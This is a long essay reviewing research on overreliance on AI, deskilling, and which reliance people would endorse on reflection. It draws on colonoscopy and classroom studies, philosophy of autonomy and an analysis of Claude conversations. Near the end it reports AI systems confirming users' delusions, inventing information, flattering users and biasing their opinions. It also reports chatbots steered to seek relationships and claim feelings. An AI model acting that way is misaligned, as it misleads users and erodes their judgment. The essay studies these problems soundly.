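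Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a user accepts every answer. A general warning then makes her reject one answer in five, roughly at random. She avoids four of the 20 wrong answers but also rejects 16 right ones. A study that counted only overreliance would record a 20% improvement, although she may well be worse off.

Teaching people about a system's particular strengths and weaknesses seems more promising, but people find the lessons hard to apply. In an experiment described by Harvard-MIT Health Sciences and Technology, only half of those trained formed an accurate picture of the AI. Even that half were right only 63% of the time, because they didn't always follow the rules they had learned.

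### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such "cognitive forcing functions" in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that required people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

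A company that chooses features by user satisfaction might therefore drop the ones that work. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) provides some support for this, although the relationships it reports are weak. Overreliance was slightly higher among people who enjoyed the task more and slightly lower among those who felt more autonomous.

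Deciding before seeing the AI's answer might also make people cling to their own. The ChatBench workers whom Kong and colleagues studied had all answered first, and they then followed GPT-4o too rarely. The analysis has no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show that answering first caused this. But a hospital that requires doctors to decide first should count how often they reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

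The method is also harder to apply to open-ended work, because someone who asks an AI to plan a project may have no answer to write down first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a test of alternatives for AI-assisted writing, such as making people consider a plan's assumptions or ask "what if" questions about it. One measure was how many participants changed their minds about whether the plan was ready, but a change of mind could also mean rejecting a good plan.

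The strongest result is still from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where combining payment with immediate feedback improved people's response to both right and wrong advice. This is hard to reproduce at work because someone has to know the right answer as soon as the user has decided. An employer could partly reproduce it by mixing in old cases with known outcomes and telling staff how they did. If 20 of a clerk's 400 cases each month were old ones, she would get regular feedback for about 5% extra work.

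### What an hour can show about years

People in these experiments encountered an unfamiliar system and answered a few questions in one short session. The results show how people respond at first, and that conditions such as payment can change that response, but not what the same people would do after five years of daily use.

The error rates are one reason. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' was wrong almost always. A lawyer who asks ten questions a day of a system that is wrong 2% of the time will get one wrong answer every five working days on average, and about 87% of her seven-question sessions will contain none. She might become less watchful because errors are rare, or she might learn which kinds of question produce them. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses would fall as far with an AI that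 is usually right.

People's lasting habits of trust also depend on whether they discover an AI's errors, and they are more likely to notice faulty code than a wrong date. Over several years, the same person could come to trust AI too little for programming and too much for history, while their average trust across the two would look well calibrated.

Longer studies mostly measure what people can do without AI. Conner-Simons, in *Your brain on AI*, describes a four-week study in which people became worse at recognising fake news unaided, though about a quarter of them felt they had improved. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets weaker mathematics learning as cognitive surrender across a whole population. That explanation is possible, but learning results don't measure whether students check an AI's answers less often than they did at first.

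Researchers could find that out by running a trial like the twenty-hospital one for longer than a year, with planted errors at a realistic rate. They would also need to count how often people reject correct answers, in case people grow more cautious over time. Until then, the 80% acceptance rate for wrong answers is best treated as applying only to a person's first hour with a system.

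## Loss of skill and the ability to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, raised concerns about the automated systems that ran chemical plants and flew aircraft. She observed that engineers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, yet they leave an operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched screens for ten years may be a beginner again when they have to take over. The operator will also need more skill than usual, because a plant that its automatic controls can't handle is probably behaving strangely.

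Bainbridge added that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have the same skills. She also thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the most spending on training.

### Three things people call deskilling

A radiologist who used to read scans well and now reads them badly has lost a skill. A trainee who has always worked with AI software on may never have acquired it, which some medical educators call "never-skilling". A third person could still do the task but has lost the will to try unaided, and gives up as soon as the software is off.

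Losing a skill, never learning it, and losing the will to use it each require different evidence. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers must know how well those people performed before using the AI system. A trainee's earlier scores would be low anyway, so the right comparison is with similar trainees who learned without the system. To detect a loss of will, researchers have to separate people who tried and failed from people who didn't try. The chances of recovery probably differ too, since relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it for the first time.

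### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The main evidence both for and against experienced people losing skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors inspect the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

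Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, according to The Hospitalist, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI. The team compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

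Random assignment makes it unlikely that the doctors kept the easier patients for the AI. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods being compared, so a change in the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. The Hospitalist also reports that detection fell further in centres with higher starting rates, which Budzyń and colleagues took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

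Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The increase from 31.9% to 36.3% disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations, because three of those with low rates did very few in the final phase.

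Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using it for their other patients. The loss of skill that Budzyń's team found in Polish doctors may therefore be temporary. If so, those doctors are only slightly dependent on the software by the withdrawal test, because they would soon regain their skill without it. Patients examined on the first day of an outage would still be worse off.

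There are other ways to reconcile the two studies. The AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. There were also only six such doctors, so the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady, although ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss. This evidence makes a modest, reversible loss among experienced doctors plausible but doesn't establish it.

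### Learning with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, it ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions and covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which had the same model but added teachers' input and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

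During practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor 127% better. When all the students then took an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The tutoring design thus prevented a loss but produced no gain in the exam, despite a 127% improvement in practice. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, which gave them little reason to use it differently.

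Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 professional programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that was able to write the whole solution. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result hardly serves its commercial interests. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

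The gap was widest on debugging, the ability to find out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the extra practice that programmers without AI got. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI. Debugging is also the skill people need most when they check AI-written code.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The groups that left the coding or debugging to it averaged 24% to 39%, while those that asked about concepts, or asked it to explain its code, averaged 65% to 86%. But each group had only two to seven members, and keener programmers may simply ask more questions. The participants also received a flat fee and had no reason to remember Trio the next day.

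In other experiments, AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher on an unaided test than the others, who averaged 56.3%, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so AI does not always harm learning.

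In one study, students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, and they were paid partly according to how well they did. Only 9% of those who used AI had it do the work for them. These students submitted much better essays than the control group, but when they wrote unaided a week later, their advantage was gone. Better evidence comes from six experiments that randomly chose some learners to be steered towards hints, explanations or their own notes. In four of the six, these learners did better on later tests than learners who had the same AI without the steering.

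All these experiments are short, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers work on a commercial mathematics platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that chatbots answer easily with problems they don't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It finds that students spent less time studying and knew less. The study didn't assign students to use AI, but its findings make it harder to dismiss the exam results from Turkey as a product of one school.

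### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers could count how often people gave up as well as how often they were wrong.

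| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak solvers with an assistant could easily solve three. This removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only six of 191 from the group with it. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to six.

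The difference in skipping could be due to chance in that second experiment, though it was clear in the reading experiment. The evidence that people did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they had less reason to persist than a doctor with a patient in front of her.

Again, the losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same share as people who never had AI.

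Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working without AI feels slower. People who rarely work without it also don't find out what they are capable of. Either process could reinforce itself over months, but the researchers tested people only minutes after removing the AI and can't say whether the effect lasted the rest of the day.

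In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after sterner warnings. This may be another sign of reluctance to work unaided, or it may just show that people paid a flat fee want to finish.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) also tested people on fractions, with 704 participants, but found no significant harm from access to AI. Those who had practised with it got 62% of the later problems right, compared with 65% for those who hadn't. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss like the one in Liu's second experiment. If the effect was smaller, a likely reason is that this assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the full answer, and fewer than 40% of people ever did. Some participants also saw messages between exercises about how much help they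 had requested and what that meant for their learning. They asked for fewer full answers and did better on the final test, scoring about the same as people who had practised without AI.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites another null result, from a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues. People did better while they had AI help, but the researchers detected no loss or gain in skill afterwards.

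### The MIT essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is much better known than most of this research. Fifty-four people wrote essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without help, and the researchers coined the term "cognitive debt" for them.

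The study is weak evidence of lost skill. Someone who lets ChatGPT draft an essay does less work, so weaker brain activity during the task is unsurprising and doesn't show that the person has become a worse writer. Lingering effects would be stronger evidence, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the session that tested for them. In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticise the preprint's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in its reported results and the difficulty of reproducing them. The trouble with recall is believable, since people remember little of a text they didn't write, but the experiments in Turkey and with Trio support the same point much better.

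### How lost skill discourages checking

In the invoice office, where 2% of entries are wrong and an error costs €500, a €4 check saves €6 on average if the clerk catches 60% of errors. Suppose that after some years of mostly correct entries, the clerk can catch only 30%. The check then saves only €3, less than it costs, so a sensible clerk stops checking. Checking was the only practice the clerk still had, so the skill keeps fading and checking becomes even less worthwhile.

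No one in this example makes a bad decision, but the office ends up worse off. When the clerk checked well, each entry cost an average of €8, with €4 for the check and €4 for the errors the clerk missed. Without checks, each entry costs €10. Over 5,000 invoices a year, the difference is €10,000.

Regaining the skill also loses money at first. Suppose 1,000 checks would raise the clerk's catch rate steadily from 30% to 60%. The office would lose about €170 over the first third of those checks, gain about €670 over the rest, and gain €2 from every later check. An office that plans a year ahead would therefore begin, but a clerk who considers one invoice at a time never would, because the first checks lose money.

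A better model can start the same loop while the clerk's skill is still intact. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1%, the office is right to stop checking. Suppose the clerk's catch rate then falls to 20%, and a later update raises the error rate to 3%. A check would have saved €9 at the clerk's old skill level, but now it saves only €3, which is less than the check costs, so the office has no reason to resume. The error rate at which checking breaks even has risen from about 1.3% to 4%.

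Halving the clerk's skill is a harsh assumption. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. The same relative fall would take the clerk from 60% to about 47%, and a check would still save about €4.70. A fall of about a quarter, the gap between the two groups of programmers, would reduce the saving to about €4.50. At these costs, checking remains worthwhile unless the clerk loses more than a third of the skill, and none of these studies shows so large a loss in experienced people. The margin is thin, however, because a check that cost €5 would not be worthwhile in either case.

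The studies also measured something slightly different from what the loop requires. Finding polyps unaided is not the same as noticing that an AI has missed one. Planted errors would test that directly, if the same people looked for them before and after a year of use. (Scheduled practice without the AI could break the loop, at some cost in working time.)

### When a lost skill matters

Before satellite navigation, a ship's officer far from land used a sextant to measure the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, noted the exact time and worked out the ship's position from printed tables. GPS gives a more accurate position in any weather. Few sailors today could navigate by the stars without it, and hardly anyone thinks shipping is worse as a result.

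The same could happen in medicine. If software finds more adenomas than any doctor, the time doctors spend maintaining their own detection skills might do more good elsewhere, and this argument gets stronger as the AI improves. Whether the argument holds for a particular skill depends on what happens when the system is down, how people can tell when the system is wrong, and where the next generation of experts will come from.

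#### Outages

GPS sometimes fails, and an enemy can jam it. The US Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation course in the 1990s and brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of these risks. But a ship needs only one or two officers who know the method, and it can slow down while they work.

A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy when its diagnostic software is unavailable, but not the reading of a scan for a possible stroke. It therefore needs a doctor on every shift who can read such scans without the software. More reliable software makes outages rarer but leaves staff less practised at working without it, which is why Bainbridge wanted the best systems to come with more training.

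#### Oversight

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for a day after its GPS aerial came loose. Several instruments can confirm a ship's position, and comparing the GPS with another instrument on the bridge would have revealed the error. The ship ran aground because the crew lacked the habit of checking, which they could have kept without knowing how to use a sextant.

Doctors often have no independent way to check the AI. A pathologist can confirm whether a removed polyp was an adenoma, but nobody examines the polyps that both the doctor and the AI missed. Doctors also need much the same judgment to overrule the AI that they have handed over to it.

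Supporters of AI reasonably reply that if the software is much better than doctors, a doctor who overrules it may do more harm than good. A hospital could oversee the software by following thousands of patients and counting later cancers. That would show whether the system had become worse overall, but only after some years, too late for patients whose cancers it had missed. Someone would still have to review those cases to work out what had gone wrong. As AI improves, hospitals may need fewer doctors who can check individual cases, but they will still need some.

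Programming includes skills of both kinds. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers who worked with AI read less documentation and learned fewer programming languages, or learned them more superficially, but got better at designing software and directing AI agents. Shen and Tamkin likewise expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less. Losing that skill is like losing celestial navigation, because the wording is in the manuals and a mistyped command usually fails at once. Losing the ability to debug is more like losing the ability to diagnose, as long as people are responsible for code that an AI wrote.

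#### New experts

The Naval Academy was able to revive celestial navigation because the method was fully written down and some people could still teach it. Books can't fully convey diagnostic judgment, which trainees acquire by making decisions about many patients and hearing from senior doctors where they went wrong.

Junior programmers are already losing some contact with senior colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews with junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and overall design. Senior staff may welcome fewer questions, but most of the juniors also said that learning through AI tended to be shallower.

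Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. People may need to know a trade before they can learn much from watching an AI do it. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is more reassuring, since its less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI and were no worse after losing it. But all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

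Employers would have trouble noticing a decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use show how people apply their existing skills, but much less about whether anyone is forming new ones. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Most senior doctors today, for example, trained before AI could read a scan. A hospital could therefore cope with outages and catch the software's mistakes for another twenty years, then lose both abilities as those doctors retired, even if none of them had lost any skill.

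## Which reliance a person would endorse on reflection

Studies of lost skill can show what people may give up by relying on an AI system, but not whether they would be wrong to give it up. One way to settle that is to let them judge for themselves, provided they have thought about it.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, accepts the forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. The same help may be wrong for someone who has said they want to become a better programmer. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other good sources of support.

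Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. It also considers it healthy for people to depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia for information, even when they can't check it, as long as the source is reliable and they would trust it less if it became unreliable. This is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust.

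Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so the passage is meant to affect what Claude does. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the model's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

### From autonomy to acceptable reliance

Anthropic gives little argument for the test, but philosophers' work on autonomy suggests one:

1. People are autonomous when they act on motives and values that they endorse.
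2. Handing over a task or a decision can be an act of that kind.
3. If reliance respects a person's autonomy and harms nobody else, it is acceptable.

It follows that reliance is acceptable if the person would approve of it after informed reflection, as long as nobody else suffers.

The first premise owes most to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Someone who consults a chatbot before every decision is in a similar position if they wish they didn't, but not if they are glad they do. Frankfurt was explaining free will, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

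But the second desire may be no more the person's own than the first, and appealing to a third only postpones the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later answered that people can be satisfied with their motives, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance. Gary Watson appealed instead to a person's judgment that an action makes sense given their values.

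These tests can give different results for the same person. Suppose a man lets a chatbot write all his messages to his sister. He is content with this, but if asked, he would admit that he values writing to her himself. He passes Frankfurt's later test but fails Watson's. The words "on reflection" suggest that Anthropic's test is closer to Watson's, so a user's satisfaction is not enough to meet it.

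Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. He held that autonomy includes the capacity to ask whether they do. On that view, reliance is worrying when it makes that question harder to ask. If a woman can decide whether she uses a chatbot too much only by asking the chatbot, she has a problem even if its answer is sensible.

Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, supports the second premise by pointing out that autonomous people can decide, after critical reflection, to take on binding obligations. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply a similar thought to AI. They suggest that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if he or she produces better code with an assistant. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and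 values.

Philosophers disagree about the third premise. Reath (1998) explains in *Contemporary accounts of the nature of personal autonomy* that, on some accounts, any values are compatible with autonomy if people accept them on their own. Other accounts also require that people can revise their values by objective standards. On these accounts, a man who asks a chatbot's permission to leave the house may lack autonomy however much he endorses the arrangement. Anthropic mostly leaves the choice to the user, but names flattery, manipulation and isolation as things people commonly recognise as corrosive. This combination seems sensible, because people's endorsement is least trustworthy when they have been flattered or isolated.

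The argument also leaves open what the person endorses. A driver may approve of using satellite navigation on every journey but not of being unable to cross town without it. To judge long-term dependence, a person has to consider the state they end up in as well as each act of reliance. They also need to know what they are likely to lose, and for most skills researchers can't yet tell them.

### When dependence changes the judge

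In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences. These form when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less.

Suppose a copywriter used to enjoy writing first drafts. After five years of having an AI system write them, he can no longer do it well, and he says he never much cared for it. He may have discovered that he prefers editing, or he may have formed an adaptive preference, meaning he stopped wanting what he can't do. Elster's work suggests that preferences learned from experience tend to last when the old option returns, while adaptive ones tend to reverse. His employer could test this by giving him three months of coaching and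 time to write drafts himself. If he then wanted to keep writing them, his earlier approval of the AI system was poor evidence that he would endorse relying on it on reflection. The test isn't conclusive, because a good coach may make almost any task enjoyable for three months.

Most people never try going without AI, which is a problem in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bernard Berofsky held that some inner states undermine autonomy because they persist unaffected by experience. A belief that one couldn't manage without AI can last in this way, because the person never finds out whether it is true.

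AI systems can also change people's opinions more directly. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people used a writing assistant, biased for or against social media, to write about whether social media is good for society. People tended to write what the assistant favoured, and leaned that way when later asked for their own opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. People can't endorse a change in their values that they don't know about, so asking only what they value now would miss the problem.

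Defenders of the test can reply that teachers, novels and marriages also change what people value, often without their noticing. If every such change invalidated later endorsement, nobody's endorsement would count. A reasonable amendment, close to what Buijsman and colleagues propose, is to ask whether the person could become aware of how their values had changed and would accept the change.

The Jakesch experiment shows that people can't rely on introspection to tell whether a change in their views is their own. A written record would help. A lawyer who starts using AI could write down which abilities she wants to keep and reread the note once a year. She would see whether she had changed her mind and could ask herself why, though the note couldn't prove that her new view is her own.

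### Before and after

Even people whose values stay the same can judge an arrangement differently once they have lived with it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking or claiming to have feelings, and others were cold and formal.

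In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People's sadness when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. The month of conversations had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

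Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, which developers typically use in training, overestimate people's long-run approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Ratings of helpfulness, however, hardly changed over the month. Early impressions may therefore be a better guide to a chatbot's usefulness than to its value as a companion. Sadness grew mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and feeling sad is not the same as concluding, on reflection, that the relationship was a mistake.

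People may judge their reliance on an AI differently before and after it develops, and it isn't obvious which judgment should count. A widower might have hated the idea of talking to a chatbot every evening but be glad of it a year later. He now knows what it is like, which he didn't before, but he also has a motive to think the year was well spent. The best response is to ask more than once, including after a break, and to prefer arrangements that people can undo. A break can give people new information about their reliance, as it did for the South Korean participants who gave up LLMs for four days.

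### What one request reveals

When a student asks for working code, Claude may not know whether she is learning to program or just needs to hand something in. The constitution warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

Suppose 15 out of 100 people who ask for code would, on reflection, rather learn to write it. The model fails those 15 if it gives everyone the code, annoys the other 85 if it gives everyone a lesson, and interrupts all 100 if it asks each person which they want. Supplying the code with a one-line offer to explain it takes little of anyone's time, but it helps only those who accept the offer in the moment.

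People's stated goals may not show which reliance they would endorse on reflection. Among the young adults whom Milton and colleagues questioned, those who called themselves dependent typically agreed strongly that they used chatbots to make life easier, and also that they used them to improve their abilities. Yet participants described dependence as eroding abilities and making people feel inadequate. Even a model given both goals couldn't determine which one mattered more for a particular request.

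What people do is also a weak guide to what they would endorse on reflection, because it depends on what the system offers first. Most people in the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues never asked for a full answer, but many would probably have accepted one if the assistant had offered it straight away.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) raises a problem with prompting people to think for themselves. A novice may benefit when a system holds back its suggestion, but an expert may find this tedious or think the system's designers doubt her competence. The paper also cites de Jong and colleagues, who found that people engaged with such prompts when they felt able to reason alone and otherwise relied on the AI, so the people who most need the practice may be less likely to do it.

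The natural solution is to let people choose in advance what kind of help they want. A user could tell a model once that she wants hints for statistics and finished work for spreadsheets, and change this whenever she likes. The model would then have to infer preferences only for users who hadn't chosen. Employers and schools complicate this, because they may want a trainee to learn something that she would happily hand over to the model.

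### What people endorse separately

People can each approve of their own reliance on AI and still all end up worse off. Suppose 1,000 gardeners in one region answer each other's questions in an online forum. A gardener who switches to a chatbot saves ten hours a year but stops posting answers. Those answers contained information about local soil and weather that the chatbot doesn't have, and they saved the other members 30 hours a year in total, or less than two minutes each. Any one gardener gains by switching, but if they all switch, each saves ten hours a year and loses about 30.

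*Who's in Charge?* cites two 2024 studies, one by Anderson and colleagues and one by Padmakumar and He, suggesting that AI assistance could make people's work more alike. Each writer may be pleased with the result, although readers would see less variety in ideas.

The reflective test works for choices that mainly affect the person making them. For other choices, people need institutions through which they can decide together, even if their reflection takes other people into account. The gardeners could ask themselves what they would endorse if everyone did the same, and they might well prefer a rule that keeps the forum alive. But until they adopt that rule, a gardener who would vote for it still saves ten hours by leaving. Claude can't fix this by treating her request differently, because her answers are only a tiny part of the forum.

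### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for reliance that people might not endorse. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

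A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has this kind of potential over a patient, because the doctor controls prescriptions and shapes what the patient believes about their own health. Whether it does any harm depends on what the doctor does with it. The study covers three kinds:

| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
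|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude systematically | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The first rate, 0.076%, corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would mean about 76,000 daily.

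The rates were much higher for personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% for software development. (A chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5% for relationships.) These percentages include moderate cases, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.076% figure.

#### How a model rated the conversations

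Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Having models read the individual conversations instead of researchers protected users' privacy and made the scale of the study possible.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because there are only four levels, and a moderate case that the model called severe would count as close enough. Small errors also matter a lot when severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. The model will also have missed some real cases. Sharma and colleagues describe the results as a broad picture, not a precise estimate.

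In this study, Anthropic was also analyzing its own product. It acknowledges that companies often use such analyses to answer their own questions instead of outsiders', and it has let three external institutions run their own studies with the same privacy-preserving tool. Outside researchers could check these rates the same way.

#### Signs of actual harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases where the potential had become real, and found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In the second group, users had typically sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, and the summaries of these conversations include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

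Regret like this is about the most direct evidence that a person does not endorse their reliance on reflection. The absence of regret is much weaker evidence that they do. Someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude, so the true rates are probably higher. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, even though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. They might have told a researcher that they endorsed their reliance, but that judgment would have rested on their false beliefs.

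#### Why single conversations can't show long-term change

The transcript of a woman asking Claude to word a difficult message can look the same whether she has asked once or every day for two years. The study didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so it can't show whether anyone became less able to judge for themselves. About one conversation in 2,500 contained severe signs of dependence, such as a user saying they couldn't get through the day without Claude, but the study has no data on how these users coped when they had to do without it.

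Sharma and colleagues compared different periods, using more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most clearly from about June 2025. But different people may have rated Claude at different times. Also, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have left ratings to complain about them, so emotional conversations would have made up more of the sample. The trend could therefore appear even if no individual had changed.

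### Two readings of users' approval

Users can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

One reading is that people's approval in the moment is a poor guide to what they would endorse on reflection. A reply that agrees with everything is pleasant to read, and its harm may appear only when a partner reacts to the user's message. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues supports this for warmth, which people liked less over time. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that almost all the models tested endorsed users' actions much more often than other people did, so users may be approving of replies that a trusted friend would not have given.

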